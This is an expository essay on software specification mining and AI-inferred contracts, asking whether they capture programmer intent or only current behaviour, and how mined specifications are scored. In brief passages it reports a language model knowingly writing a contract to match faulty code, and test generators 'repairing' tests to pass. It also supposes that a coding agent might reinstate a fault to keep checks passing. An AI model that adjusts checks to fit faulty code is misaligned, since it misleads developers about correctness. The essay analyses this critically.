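# Testing whether AI-inferred specifications capture intent or only current behaviour

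## Specifications, code and intent

A specification states what a program must do. It can be prose, a check inside the code or a formula in a formal language. Computer scientists have never quite agreed on what the word means, and Partridge and Galton (1995) catalogued a range of overlapping meanings in *The Specification of 'Specification'*. For judging software, it is enough to treat the specification as the standard against which people measure the program.

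Programmers traditionally wrote the specification before the code, if they wrote one at all. With large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, developers can now easily do the reverse by giving a model existing code and asking it for contracts, tests or documentation. A specification that a tool or model derives from code is called an inferred specification. People and other AI systems often treat it as the standard of correctness, so if the original code was wrong, the specification may define the faulty behaviour as correct.

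Intent is what the people responsible for a program want it to do, whether or not it does so. Current behaviour is what the program does now, faults included. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* locates intent in the minds of customers, users and other interested parties. In its example of a phone app, people want to stop annoying calls from call centres, and a specification turns that wish into definite requirements, such as keeping a blacklist of numbers and checking each incoming call against it. A specification can therefore be wrong, since a program could meet it exactly and still not do what anybody wanted.

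Take an online shop that wants delivery to be free on orders of 50 or more, with all prices in whole units of currency. The shop's programmer wrote this:

```python
def free_delivery(total):
    return total > 50
```

A customer whose order comes to exactly 50 pays for delivery. Since totals are whole numbers, 50 is the only total at which the code differs from what the shop wants. Under both rules, a customer pays for delivery at 49 and gets it free at 51.

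### Contracts, invariants, oracles and verifiers

A contract sets out preconditions, which a caller must meet, and postconditions, which the function must deliver in return. Eiffel Software, whose programming language has contracts built in, explains the idea with an airline ticket. The passenger must be at Santa Barbara airport at least five minutes before departure, bring only acceptable baggage and pay the fare. In return, the airline gets the passenger to Chicago. For the delivery function, a precondition might be that the total is a non-negative whole number. The postcondition would be that the function returns true exactly when the total is 50 or more. A caller who passes in −3 has broken the contract, so the function doesn't have to meet the postcondition.

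An invariant is a condition that holds at a given point in the program on every execution. For example, the basket's total might always equal the sum of its item prices at the start of the shop's checkout. An invariant that a tool has derived from recorded runs is only known to have held on those runs.

A test oracle is whatever decides whether a test's result is right. The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (2025) distinguishes it from the test prefix, which sets up the situation and calls the code. In a test of `free_delivery(50)`, the call is the prefix and the assertion that it should return true is the oracle. Researchers use the term "oracle problem" for the old difficulty of deciding what an oracle should be based on.

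A verifier is a program that tries to prove that code meets a formal specification on all permitted inputs, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is one of the best jobs to give a language model, because the proof checker rejects any proof with invalid hallucinated steps and the model has to try again. This is right about proofs, but the checker cannot detect that a specification fails to capture intent. If the specification reads "free exactly when the total is above 50" and the code reads `total > 50`, the proof is short and valid even if an order of exactly 50 was meant to qualify.

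Language models now write all of these. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, arranges the checkable forms by how much they pin down:

- Tests give the expected output for particular inputs.
- Code contracts are assertions, preconditions, postconditions and invariants that the computer evaluates while the program runs.
- Logical contracts can make claims about every element of a list or every possible input, so they need a verifier.
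- Domain-specific languages are specialised notations in which the specification is complete enough for a tool to generate correct code from it.

The list excludes prose documentation because no machine can check it directly. Recent research covers much of this range. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) trains models to write executable assertions about a program's state partway through a run. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026), models write preconditions and postconditions for VeriFast, a verifier. In *Can Formal Specifications Be Synthesized from Tests Alone?* (2026), a model produces contracts for Java methods from tests and a record of what happened when they ran.

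### Describing and prescribing

The same statement about a program can be a theory of what the program does or a specification of what it should do, and the wording does not reveal which. Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, illustrates this with a short program for the greatest common divisor. Suppose somebody finds the program on a scrap of paper, does not know the language, runs it on a few inputs and guesses that it computes the greatest common divisor. The guess is a theory, so if a later run contradicts it, the sensible response is to drop the guess and leave the program alone. Now suppose an engineer sets out to build a program that computes the greatest common divisor. The definition is identical, but here it is a specification, so the engineer fixes any mismatch by changing the program. People decide whether the statement or the program must change when the two disagree.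 Turner uses the term "correctness jurisdiction" for the authority that a specification has and a theory lacks.

"Delivery is free exactly when the total is above 50" therefore accurately describes the shop's code, but it is false as a requirement.

Turner also describes a legitimate way for a theory to become a specification. Analysts interview clients, form a theory of what the clients want, revise it until it stops changing, and then adopt it as the standard for the software. Borrowing from Wittgenstein, Turner says that the theory has "hardened into a rule". An inferred specification can become the standard in much the same way, but when the code was the only evidence, it began as a theory of the code, formed without consulting the client.

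Describing current behaviour can still be useful. Michael Feathers, who writes about old and poorly understood code, recommends it as a deliberate technique. In *Characterization Testing*, Feathers takes a function that seems to strip web-page tags from text and writes a test with a dummy expected value. The test fails, the failure message shows what the function actually returned, and Feathers pastes that value into the test. Programmers can then rewrite the function and learn at once if they have changed the recorded behaviour. The same kind of record helps when a company moves an old system to a new platform and risks losing behaviour that nobody knew was there. One of the tests records that the function turns a bare pair of angle brackets into nothing, and Feathers notes that whether this is a fault depends on the context.

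Feathers also gives an example where behaviour and intent are hard to separate. Early in Feathers's career, users complained about a bug fix because they had come to depend on the behaviour it removed. Feathers concludes that a system in production in a way "becomes its own specification". Long use can turn an accident into a feature, so current behaviour is some evidence of what people want. But the users' complaints revealed the dependence, and the old code would have been the same if nobody had depended on that behaviour.

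Much industrial testing relies on descriptions of what code currently does. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, distinguish hardening tests, which pass today and guard against later damage, from catching tests, which fail today and may expose an existing fault. Most automatic generators produce hardening tests, because they can use the previous version of the program as an oracle and expect the next version to behave the same way. But a test that must pass on the current code cannot find faults already in it. Harman and colleagues call this the Regression Only Trap, a regression being something that used to work and has stopped working. At Meta, where they developed these ideas, engineers review each generated test and confirm that it is right to pass before it joins the suite. This review is where a description could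 properly become a requirement. Without it, the description is treated as a requirement even though nobody has decided that it should be.

### Why code alone cannot settle intent

Suppose a second shop really does want free delivery only above 50, and its programmer correctly writes `return total > 50`. The two shops have identical files, but the first shop's is faulty and the second's is correct. Any procedure that reads only the file must treat both shops alike, so a definite answer about an order of exactly 50 will be wrong for one of them. A more capable model would have the same problem, because the file doesn't record what each shop intended.

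Inferring intent requires evidence beyond the function's behaviour. A constant named `MINIMUM_FOR_FREE_DELIVERY` would suggest that 50 itself qualifies, as would a comment reading "free from 50". The code that calls the function might show the customer a banner, "spend 1 more for free delivery", when the basket stands at 49. An existing test might include an order of exactly 50, or a requirements document might state the rule. Without any of these, the inference would have to rely on general knowledge of how shops usually word such offers. All this evidence can be out of date or mistaken, but it can differ between the two shops even though the function is the same.

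Researchers have built tools around several of these sources. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) say in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* that language models can exploit naming conventions, which older test generators could not. AugmenTest, a tool covered in the unit-testing survey, prompts a model to infer a method's intended behaviour from its documentation and the developers' comments. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) bases its contracts on a function's callers. Code is still the most common source in the work on oracles that *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) reviews, where 75% of the prompts include the program under test, 30% a specification and 20% documentation.

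A model can often infer the intent of a familiar program from general knowledge. Granberry, Ahrendt and Johansson (2025), in *Seeking Specifications*, gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 50 short C programs, some with faults that the researchers had planted, and asked it for formal contracts. The programs included 20 staples of undergraduate courses, such as binary search, and 10 more advanced but famous algorithms. In nearly 600 attempts, the model failed to identify the program's purpose only three times. In those three, the fault had changed the program so much that it looked like a different, equally coherent one. The delivery rule presents the same problem, because "above 50" and "50 or more" are both coherent offers and a model cannot learn from a textbook which one a particular shop has chosen.

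The same experiment showed that a model could recognise a program's intent and still not specify it. One program was supposed to check whether a word reads the same in both directions, but it began its comparison one place too far to the right, on the marker that ends every string in C. DeepSeek-R1 spotted the mistake, reasoned that it had to annotate the code "as is", and wrote a contract to match the faulty version. Granberry and colleagues found a statement of this kind in every reasoning trace they examined. When they changed the prompt to say that the code might contain faults and to ask for the intended behaviour, the contracts moved closer to the intent. So the model had interpreted the original request as asking for a description of what the code did. A developer who saw only the finished contract could not have known this, because the contract was written in the notation used for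 requirements.

### The assumption that the program is correct

Much of this work rests on the assumption that the existing program already does what it should. Konstantinou and colleagues identify this assumption in EvoSuite and KLEE, two established test generators whose oracles record what the code does and treat it as correct. Sometimes a tool's developers state their assumptions openly. In *Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference*, Tuli, Bojarczuk and colleagues (2023) derived tests for Meta's safety systems from logs of how the company had dealt with harmful posts, and stated their assumption that its human reviewers had judged those posts accurately.

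More often, the procedure itself assumes that the code is correct. The Java method described earlier checks each candidate contract against the implementation and sends it back for revision if the two disagree. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) describe a similar practice in test generators in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*. When a new test fails, a human developer investigates whether the code or the test is at fault, whereas a generator typically repairs or discards the test. In the delivery example, the one informative test asserts that an order of 50 gets free delivery. It fails on the shop's code, so the generator discards it or "repairs" it by changing true to false.

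Assuming that the program is correct does little harm when the goal is to guard against unplanned change, since the aim is to keep its behaviour as it is. An evaluator testing whether a specification captures intent cannot assume this, because whether the program is correct is part of the question.

### Three specifications for the delivery rule

Three candidate specifications for the shop's function show the outcomes that an evaluation has to tell apart.

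| Delivery is free … | As a postcondition | Type |
|---|---|---|
| exactly when the total is above 50 | `result == (total > 50)` | code-copying |
| exactly when the total is 50 or more | `result == (total >= 50)` | faithful |
| whenever the total is 100 or more | `total < 100 or result` | weak |

A code-copying specification states a fault in the code as if it were a requirement. A faithful specification matches the intent, so only correct code satisfies it. Both correct and faulty code satisfy a weak specification. Here the weak candidate does not constrain any order below 100, including the only one the fault affects.

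Weak specifications are easy to write and easy to miss. Lahiri describes a formal specification, written by GPT-4, for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both inputs and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", yet a function that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it. Harman and colleagues describe a Python test that uses the expression `not locs` to check that a new product's list of suppliers is empty. The expression is also true when the list is missing, so a constructor that fails to create the list passes.

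A weak specification leaves the shop no worse off, apart from some false confidence, but the code-copying one causes trouble when someone fixes the code. If a customer complains about paying for delivery on an order of 50, and a programmer corrects the function by changing `>` to `>=`, the check built on the code-copying specification fails, just as it would if the programmer had broken something. Charoosaei and colleagues point out that somebody then has to work out whether the code or the test is wrong, which can mean going back through recent changes to both. A hurried developer, or a coding agent instructed to keep every check passing, may put the fault back.

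## How mining tools inferred rules from running code

A verifier is of little use without a formal specification, but programmers were reluctant to write specifications. From about 2000, researchers therefore built specification miners, programs that derive rules from existing software. A miner starts from what software does, so its designers need a further assumption to infer what the software should do. That assumption largely determines which faults the miner can expose and which it will record as requirements.

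### Taking common behaviour as correct

In *Mining Specifications*, Ammons, Bodík and Larus (2002) tried to learn the order in which programs must call an interface's functions. Their running example is a small server that communicates through sockets, the operating system's endpoints for network connections. The server should create a socket, bind it to an address, listen, accept connections, serve each one and close the socket. The example program does this on every path except one, where it returns early and leaves the socket open.

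If the condition rarely holds, a recording of an ordinary run will not contain the mistake. A miner can then learn the right protocol from ordinary runs of a faulty program, and a verifier can check every path against that protocol and find the bad one. The procedure has five steps:

1. A tracer wraps each function of the interface, so that every call leaves a line in a log with its arguments and its result.
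2. An annotator links calls that share a value. If `socket` returned 7 and `bind` received 7, then `bind` depends on `socket`. An expert has to specify beforehand which arguments and results can carry such links.
3. An extractor cuts the log into scenarios, which are short groups of linked calls around a call that the user has chosen, such as `accept`. It replaces the actual values with standard names, so that a scenario with sockets 7 and 8 looks the same as one with sockets 7 and 10.
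4. A learner turns the scenarios into a state machine, a diagram of states joined by permitted calls, and weights each transition by how often the scenarios use it. It merges states that tend to have the same continuations, so the machine also accepts some sequences that nobody recorded.
5. A pruning step removes the transitions that a scenario is unlikely to pass through, and an expert inspects what is left.

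Ammons and colleagues explain why the procedure needs an assumption about frequency. If the logs may contain unmarked mistakes, any set of logs is compatible with any set of rules, so there is no basis for choosing between the rules. They therefore assume a probability distribution that makes correct scenarios likely and incorrect ones unlikely. In the paper's words, "common behavior is often correct behavior". The project's web page, *Specification Mining*, omits the "often" and describes the learning step as taking a "vote" on what programs commonly do.

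Ammons and colleagues tried the miner on programs for X11, a windowing system. Under the X11 conventions manual, a program that claims ownership of the selection, the mechanism behind cut and paste, must pass along the timestamp of the event that triggered the claim. When they trained the miner on all the programs at once, it did not find this rule, because several of the programs broke it.

They then switched to a slower process. They mined a rule from one program, checked the next program's log against it, and had an expert look at each failure. If the program had obeyed the manual, the expert added its log to the training set and the miner produced a more general rule. Of the 15 logs they checked this way, four passed. Six failed because the mined rule was still too narrow, and two because of real bugs. The other three came from programs that harmlessly used the selection for their own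 communication protocol. The final state machine closely matched the manual, and finding two bugs with so few programs is a good result. But the expert had consulted the manual to decide which logs to admit, so the process relied on a written statement of intent after frequency had proved inadequate.

### Keeping whatever no run contradicts

*Dynamically Discovering Likely Program Invariants to Support Program Evolution* (Ernst, Cockrell and colleagues, 2001) describes Daikon, a tool that infers invariants instead of call orders. The user runs a program on a set of tests while added code logs the values of variables at the entry and exit of each function. Daikon has a fixed list of templates, such as "x is constant", "x lies between a and b", "x leaves remainder a when divided by b", "y = ax + b" and "this list is in order". It forms candidate invariants by applying each template to every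 suitable variable, pair or triple, including derived quantities such as the length or sum of a list. It then goes through the log and drops each candidate at the first value that contradicts it.

Some of the survivors will be coincidences, so Daikon estimates how likely each pattern would be if the values were random. Suppose a variable could take any of r values, zero among them, and s observations never include zero. The chance of this is

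(1 − 1/r)^s

If a variable has 10 equally likely values, the chance that 50 observations would all miss zero is about 0.5%. That is below the 1% limit that Ernst and colleagues used, so Daikon would report that the variable is never zero. With 20 observations the chance is about 12%, and Daikon would not report this. Ernst and colleagues use the figure only to decide whether a pattern is worth showing to a programmer, and they point out that it is not the probability that the invariant holds on all inputs.

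Daikon relies on tests that cover enough of the program's behaviour to include counterexamples to false patterns. Anyone who uses its output as a specification also has to assume that the recorded runs were correct.

The delivery function from the previous section shows how much depends on the tests. The shop wants free delivery from 50 upwards, and the code reads `total > 50`. Suppose a miner in Daikon's style looks for range limits, separately for runs where delivery was free and runs where the customer paid, and also for common remainders. (A handful of runs would never pass the statistical filter, so the example leaves it out.)

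| Totals in the tests | Delivery is free only at | Customer pays only at | Remainder pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80 | 60 or more | 40 or less | every total is a multiple of 20 |
| 20, 49, 51, 80 | 51 or more | 49 or less | none |
| 20, 49, 50, 51, 80 | 51 or more | 50 or less | none |

The rules in the top row are mostly accidents. Correct code would break them on an order of 45, where the customer should pay. In the middle row, the limit of 49 for paying customers is what the shop wants, but the two limits together leave no permitted outcome for an order of 50. The bottom row adds an order of 50, the only test that could expose the fault. The faulty function charges the customer, so the miner raises the correct limit of 49 to 50. The mined rules are now a complete code-copying specification, and the better test suite has moved them further from the intent.

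Ernst and colleagues asked two programmers to extend `replace`, an uncommented 563-line text-substitution program, and gave them the invariants that Daikon had mined from 100 of the program's 5,542 tests. From reading the code, the programmers expected one index always to be smaller than another on entry to a certain function, but Daikon reported only that it was smaller or equal. The programmers searched the log for the cases of equality and found calls in which an index had run past the end of a 100-element array, a bug that apparently nobody had noticed despite the thousands of tests. The mined invariant was a weak specification, but it led the programmers to the bug because they had their own expectation to compare it with.

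Another experiment by Ernst and colleagues suggests that this loss of strength is common. They ran Daikon on 424 student solutions to the same exercise, on dividing pizzas fairly, and looked for eight invariants chosen from the output for programs with perfect grades. Programs with low grades tended to show fewer of the eight. Part of the difference arose because some programs calculated a key value inside a print statement and never stored it in a variable that Daikon could examine. Still, a fault can evidently remove an intended rule from the output without putting a false one in its place, and a reviewer who only checks whether the reported rules look sensible would not notice.

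In *Automatic Inference and Effective Application of Temporal Specifications*, Yang and Evans object that Daikon keeps a rule only if every run satisfies it. If a program fails to release a lock on a few runs, Daikon discards the rule that it should release the lock. Their tool, Perracotta, assumes that the recorded runs are mostly correct, so it looks for the dominant pattern and tolerates some violations. These violations are worth examining because they may be bugs.

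### Treating exceptions as probable mistakes

In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior*, Engler, Chen and colleagues (2001) looked for such exceptions in the source code of the Linux and OpenBSD operating systems, without running it. They treated the code as evidence of what its programmers believed.

Some of these beliefs are certain. A pointer is a variable that holds a memory address, and a null pointer holds no usable one. A programmer who follows a pointer must believe that it is not null. One Linux driver tested whether a pointer was null and, if it was, followed it anyway to print an error message. The test and the use contradict each other, so the code is wrong whichever belief is true. Three checks for contradictory or redundant beliefs about pointers found 205 bugs in one version of Linux, with 40 false alarms. This part of the method is the safest inference in the early mining literature because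 it doesn't depend on what most of the code does. But it only catches code that contradicts itself, so it can't tell whether `total > 50` is wrong.

Other patterns only suggest a belief. If a call to `spin_lock` is followed once by a call to `spin_unlock`, the pairing may be a coincidence. If it happens 999 times out of 1,000, the pairing is probably a rule and the remaining case is probably a mistake. Engler and colleagues scored the patterns with a standard statistic:

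z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of places where the rule could apply, e is the number that follow it, and p₀ is an expected share, usually 0.9. A pattern that holds 999 times in 1,000 scores about 10.4, while one that holds 9 times in 10 scores zero. People inspect the suspected errors from the highest score down and stop when too many are false alarms. The paper's stated assumption is that "Programmers are usually right".

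One use of the score was to find which functions can fail. If nearly all callers check a function's result before using it, a caller that skips the check is suspect. This search found 195 bugs across the two systems, with 37 false alarms, and 116 of the bugs involved functions the researchers had not known could fail. Here the majority's behaviour was good evidence of intent because it reflected the caution of many programmers working on different parts of a large system.

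The same arithmetic can also list correct code as a suspected error. Suppose the shop has 30 offers of the form "spend this much or more", and 29 of the functions correctly use `>=` while the delivery function uses `>`. The pattern scores about 1.2 and the delivery function is the exception, so a reviewer who reads far enough down the list will find the fault. Now suppose somebody wrote `>` in one function and pasted it into 28 others, and another programmer correctly used `>=` in the last one. The score is still about 1.2, because the formula uses only the counts, but the exception on the list is now the correct function.

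Engler and colleagues found mistakes copied on this scale. In five device drivers, the code failed to release a lock after an error, and a misplaced pointer check appeared in 20 locations. They could still detect both mistakes, because enough other code followed the lock rule and the pointer check contradicted the code around it. They also found a more awkward case in a commercial system. The function `GetFrame` had once been able to fail, and its callers checked for that. The function later changed so that it never returned at all, but nobody updated the callers, and programmers writing new code took the old checks as the right way to use it. A tool that inferred its rule from the majority of those callers would have preserved a requirement that no longer existed.

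### Giving more weight to better code

*Specification Mining with Few False Positives* (Le Goues and Weimer, 2009) describes a miner designed not to count copies of the same mistake as independent evidence for a rule. Le Goues and Weimer compare mining to learning English grammar from high-school essays, where the essays of passing students should be trusted more than those of failing ones. Their miner looks for rules of the form "a call to `a` must be followed by a call to `b`". A false positive is a candidate rule that a correct program may break. For example, the rule that a program must fetch the next element of a list after checking that one exists is a false positive, because a correct program may check and then not fetch it.

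Le Goues and Weimer attribute false-positive rates of 90 to 99% to earlier miners. On a million lines of Java, a miner based on Engler's ranking produced 2,808 candidates, of which 13 were real rules. An earlier miner by Weimer and Necula produced 649, of which 69 were real. Engler and colleagues reported much better figures, but they counted false alarms among the suspected bugs they inspected, starting with the most promising. Le Goues and Weimer counted false rules, and they ran Engler's ranking without the human guidance it relies on, such as lists of important functions. The two sets of figures therefore don't contradict each other.

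The quality-based miner lists possible paths through each function and scores each one. The scores cover how recently and how often the code changed, how much of the project's history its last author contributed, whether it was copied, how readable it is, whether the path can actually occur, how often it is likely to run, and how many other paths the function has. For each candidate rule, the miner compares the paths that follow it with those that break it. A linear regression, fitted to candidates that people had already labelled as real or false, combines these scores with the usual counts, and the miner reports the candidates that pass a cutoff.

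An example from Ptolemy II, a Java program for design modelling, shows why this might work. Ranking by counts alone placed two candidate rules close together in a list of 655. One was a real rule that a program which gets read access must later announce that it has finished reading. The other was a chance pairing of two calls. Paths that followed the real rule had an average predicted frequency of 39%, against 4% for paths that broke it, which fits the idea that mistakes survive in code that seldom runs. For the chance pairing, the average was 31% for paths that followed it and 58% for paths that broke it.

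On more than 800,000 lines of Java, a version of the miner that balanced precision against recall reported 156 candidate rules, of which 49 were real (69% false). A stricter version reported 21, with one false. *Measuring Code Quality to Improve Specification Mining* (2012) covered 1.5 million lines and reported false-positive rates of 63% for the balanced version and 3% for the strict one. The strict version was more accurate but found only about a third as many real rules as the Weimer and Necula miner. The researchers counted a rule as real if they judged it to be required after looking at the source, comments and documentation. When they rechecked 120 of these judgements, they changed one.

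The best evidence that quality matters comes from a simpler test in the 2012 study. Le Goues and Weimer ran the unmodified Weimer and Necula miner on different portions of the recorded paths. The miner found 65% of the rules it could find with all the paths when it used only the highest-quality quarter. It found 43% with a random quarter and 2% with the lowest-quality quarter. It is less clear which signs of quality to trust. The strongest sign was predicted frequency in the 2009 study and recent change in the 2012 study. The author's share of the project's history had no detectable effect in 2009 but a significant one in 2012.

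### Where the assumptions break down

All of these methods have trouble with a fault that every execution shares. The shop's function charges every customer whose order comes to exactly 50, so the logs contain no exception for a miner to detect. Signs of quality could make this worse, because a one-line function written by a senior developer, unchanged for years and run on every order would score well on almost all of them. The socket example worked because the mistake was on a rare path. If the server had never closed its socket, the final call would have been missing from every log and from the learned protocol. *From Uncertainty to Belief* (Kremenek, Twohey and colleagues, 2006) combines more kinds of evidence, but this can help only if some of that evidence does not come from the same mistake.

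A miner can also make the opposite error and forbid uses that are correct but rare. In the 2012 study, the strict miner inferred one false rule, that a program must commit any database transaction it begins (make its changes permanent). The program may also legally roll the transaction back (undo its changes), but few of the recorded paths did so, and the quality scores were too similar to separate this rule from the real one. A bug-finder that enforced the mined rule would report every legitimate rollback as a bug. Ammons and colleagues had the same difficulty with pruning. Their expert kept three states of the X11 machine with likelihoods of only 5, 6 and 9% but removed two with 13 and 20%, so no single threshold could have reproduced those choices.

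Rules that hold only because of the chosen test inputs are easier to deal with, because more varied tests remove them. Ernst and colleagues took a textbook program that sums an array and ran it on 100 random arrays with 7 to 13 elements. Daikon correctly reported that the result equals the sum, but it also reported that the array always has between 7 and 13 elements. The second invariant disappeared when they varied the lengths more widely. A single array of three elements would be enough to refute the lower limit of seven. In `replace`, Daikon reported that the program called two functions equally often, which was true only because none of the 100 tests had taken a particular branch.

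## How mined specifications were scored

Most miners need the code they learn from to be mostly correct. *Specification Mining*, the web page of the Ammons miner, assumes that programs in everyday use have few enough bugs to give "strong hints" of the right rules. Many researchers repeated that assumption when they scored the results, rather than testing it, because they took their scoring standard from the same code or from runs of it.

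### Comparing state machines

The Ammons miner and many later ones produce a state machine that accepts some sequences of calls and rejects the rest. To score it, researchers compare it with a reference machine that they regard as correct. They generate sequences from both machines and calculate two shares:

- Precision is the share of the mined model's sequences that the reference accepts. It falls when the mined model permits wrong sequences.
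- Recall is the share of the reference's sequences that the mined model accepts. It falls when the mined model forbids right ones.

The F-score combines the two:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the reference accepts 90 of 100 sequences from the mined model, and the mined model accepts 60 of 100 sequences from the reference. Precision is 0.90, recall is 0.60 and the F-score is 1.08/1.50 = 0.72. The formula penalises a gap between precision and recall, so a model that accepted one correct sequence and nothing else would have perfect precision but usually an F-score near zero.

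Le and colleagues used these measures in *Synergizing Specification Miners through Model Fissions and Fusions* to evaluate SpecForge, a tool that combines seven existing miners. SpecForge runs all seven on the same recordings and breaks each miner's machine into simple rules about pairs of calls, such as "a is never immediately followed by b". It then builds a new machine from the rules that all seven machines satisfy. On average across 13 Java classes, the references accepted 90.57% of what SpecForge's machines permitted (precision), and the machines accepted 54.58% of what the references permitted (recall). SpecForge's average F-score was 64.21%, compared with 56.45% for the best single miner.

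These figures are only as meaningful as the reference state machines used for scoring. Other researchers had made those machines, including Krka, Brun and Medvidovic in *Automatic Mining of Specifications from Invocation Traces and Method Invariants*. Le and colleagues checked them against the classes' published documentation, corrected a few errors and left out one class that had no documentation. Because the libraries' authors had published that documentation, the references have a real connection to intent. But as Krka and colleagues point out, library documentation often describes each method separately and omits the intended order of calls, which is what a state machine adds. Somebody had to decide what counted as correct wherever the documentation didn't specify it.

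One of the classes, `StringTokenizer`, shows how hard that can be. It splits a text into pieces. `hasMoreTokens` reports whether any pieces are left, and `nextToken` returns the next one. Le and colleagues say that a correct model should reject a program that checks once and then calls `nextToken` twice in a row, because the second call may fail. Yet they list as correct a program that calls `nextToken` straight after creating the object, without checking, and that call also fails if the text is empty. Two calls in a row work whenever two pieces are left, so the standard rejects some uses that the library permits, but it doesn't consistently require a check before each call.

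Le and colleagues also followed an earlier practice of removing from each reference any state or transition that did not appear in the recorded runs. This is fair to the miner, which cannot learn about calls that were never made. But if every recorded program mistakenly left its socket open, this would also remove the closing step from the reference, and the omission would not affect the score.

The reference itself can come from faulty code. Suppose the shop's order library should refuse new items once the customer has paid, but a fault lets them through. One mined model copies the fault. Another forbids adding items after payment, as the shop wants, and otherwise matches the first. Suppose also that 20 of every 100 sequences generated from a machine with the fault add an item after payment.

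| Reference | Model | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| drawn from the faulty library | code-copying | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| drawn from the faulty library | faithful | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| drawn from what the shop wants | code-copying | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| drawn from what the shop wants | faithful | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two models swap places when the reference changes. With a reference drawn from the library, the faithful model appears to be too strict.

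### When the code contradicts the reference

*Adversarial Specification Mining* (Kang and Lo, 2020) describes DICE, a tool that mines ordering rules from test runs and then uses a modified version of EvoSuite to search for new runs that break the rules. DICE treats each such run as a sign that the original tests were too narrow, and builds a state machine from the enlarged set of runs. On 11 Java classes, it had an average F-score of 87.8%, compared with 68.4% for DSM, an earlier miner based on deep learning.

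DICE generated runs that contradicted the reference for `ZipOutputStream`, a class that writes compressed files. Kang and Lo concluded from these runs that the reference lacked a transition, which they call "a minor inaccuracy". They added the transition and reported a score of 100% for DICE on that class. They were probably right, as it is easy to leave a transition out of such a model. But a run that the reference forbids could also result from a fault in the library, and the run alone cannot show which is wrong. If researchers always settle such conflicts in favour of the code, each correction brings the reference closer to current behaviour.

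The search for counterexamples also favours current behaviour over intent. On three classes where human experts had already labelled every possible rule of six simple types, DICE's test generator found counterexamples to over 93% of the false rules. That is an impressive result if the library is correct, but if it has a bug, a thorough search will also find runs that break an intended rule, and the miner will discard that rule.

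Researchers have also criticised how these scores are calculated. *Rigorous Assessment of Model Inference Accuracy using Language Cardinality* (2022) objects that scores based on randomly generated sequences carry avoidable uncertainty and depend on the generator's settings, and it replaces sampling with an exact method based on counting. Le and colleagues had already scored the same miners differently from Krka and colleagues, and attributed the difference to their own stricter way of generating sequences. Kang and Lo show two different models of `StringTokenizer` that both score 100%, although one could mislead a programmer into thinking that `nextToken` is always safe if nobody calls `hasMoreTokens`.

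Polyvyanyy, Solti and colleagues (2020), in *Monotone Precision and Recall Measures for Comparing Executions and Specifications of Dynamic Systems*, define measures that always rise when the executions and the specification have more behaviour in common and nothing else changes. They report that existing measures in process mining, which reconstructs business processes from logs, lack this property. In their application, specifications are scored against the log. Recall is the share of recorded behaviour that the specification allows, and precision is the share of specified behaviour that the log contains. A specification that allowed exactly the recorded behaviour, including every fault, would therefore get a perfect score on both. The new measures gauge agreement with the log more reliably, but they don't test whether the specification captures what was intended.

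### Labelling rules by hand

Miners like Daikon produce lists of separate conditions, so people can judge them one at a time. In *Are My Invariants Valid?*, Hellendoorn, Polozov and colleagues (2019) ran Daikon on seven C# projects and labelled nearly 500 of the resulting preconditions and postconditions, covering 35 methods. Two experienced developers rated each method's conditions after looking at the code, any documentation, the callers and related classes. They judged 31.7% valid, 42.6% invalid and 25.7% irrelevant to the method.

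Many of the invalid conditions held only in the tests. For instance, Daikon reported that a counter was always zero before a method increased it, because the tests called that method only once on each counter. It also reported that a variable was never null, although the method that used it began by checking for null. The check shows that the programmer expected that the variable could be null, so in this case the source code contained evidence of intent that the recorded runs lacked.

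The labelling rules are less helpful when the code itself is wrong. Raters marked a relevant condition as invalid only if they had convincing evidence that it did not hold, and marked every other relevant condition as valid. Hellendoorn and colleagues acknowledge that this probably overstates the valid share slightly. For example, a rater might see the shop's function, `return total > 50`, and the mined condition that an order of 50 does not qualify for free delivery. The condition holds on every possible run, so the rater has to mark it valid unless a comment, a caller or a document contradicts it.

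Hellendoorn and colleagues also tried to produce labels automatically. They inferred conditions from random tenths of each test suite and accepted those that held across all the samples. Among the hand-labelled conditions they could compare, this procedure accepted nearly 30% of those that people had called invalid and all of those called irrelevant.

The weak automatic labels also distorted a comparison between two neural networks. One was given the condition and the method's code, and the other was given only the condition. Hellendoorn and colleagues measured how reliably each network ranked valid conditions above invalid ones, where guessing would score 50%. On the automatic labels, the two networks scored within three percentage points of each other, so the code seemed almost useless. On the hand-made labels, the network given the code scored 83.0% and the other scored 60.9%.

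In a more recent comparison, the raters were not told which tool had produced each condition. Arvan, Ernst and Kellogg (2026), in *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection*, compared Daikon with their own tool, Oca. Oca gives a language model the method's code and information about the surrounding class, asks it for candidate conditions, and then discards any candidate that fails during the project's tests. The researchers took 50 conditions from each tool, spread over 19 methods in six Java projects. One researcher removed the tools' names and rewrote Daikon's notation as Java. The other two judged the conditions independently and agreed on 89 of the 100.

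The raters classed 38 of Daikon's 50 conditions as false positives (76%) and 9 of Oca's (18%). Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large, but the comparison has two weaknesses. On three of the six projects, Daikon could not process complete recordings, so it worked from samples that might have omitted counterexamples. The blinding was also imperfect. On average, 23% of Oca's conditions in these projects called one of the project's own methods, which Daikon's templates cannot do, so an informed rater could have guessed that some conditions came from Oca.

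It is less clear how well the labels measure intent. Arvan and colleagues counted a condition as valid if it followed from "the program's semantics and the expressed programmer intent", but these two standards conflict in faulty code. The condition that an order of 50 does not qualify follows from the shop's code but contradicts the shop's intent, so it is not valid. Nor is it a false positive, which Arvan and colleagues define as an invalid condition that survived only because the tests missed a counterexample, since this condition has no counterexample. The published results have no third category for such conditions.

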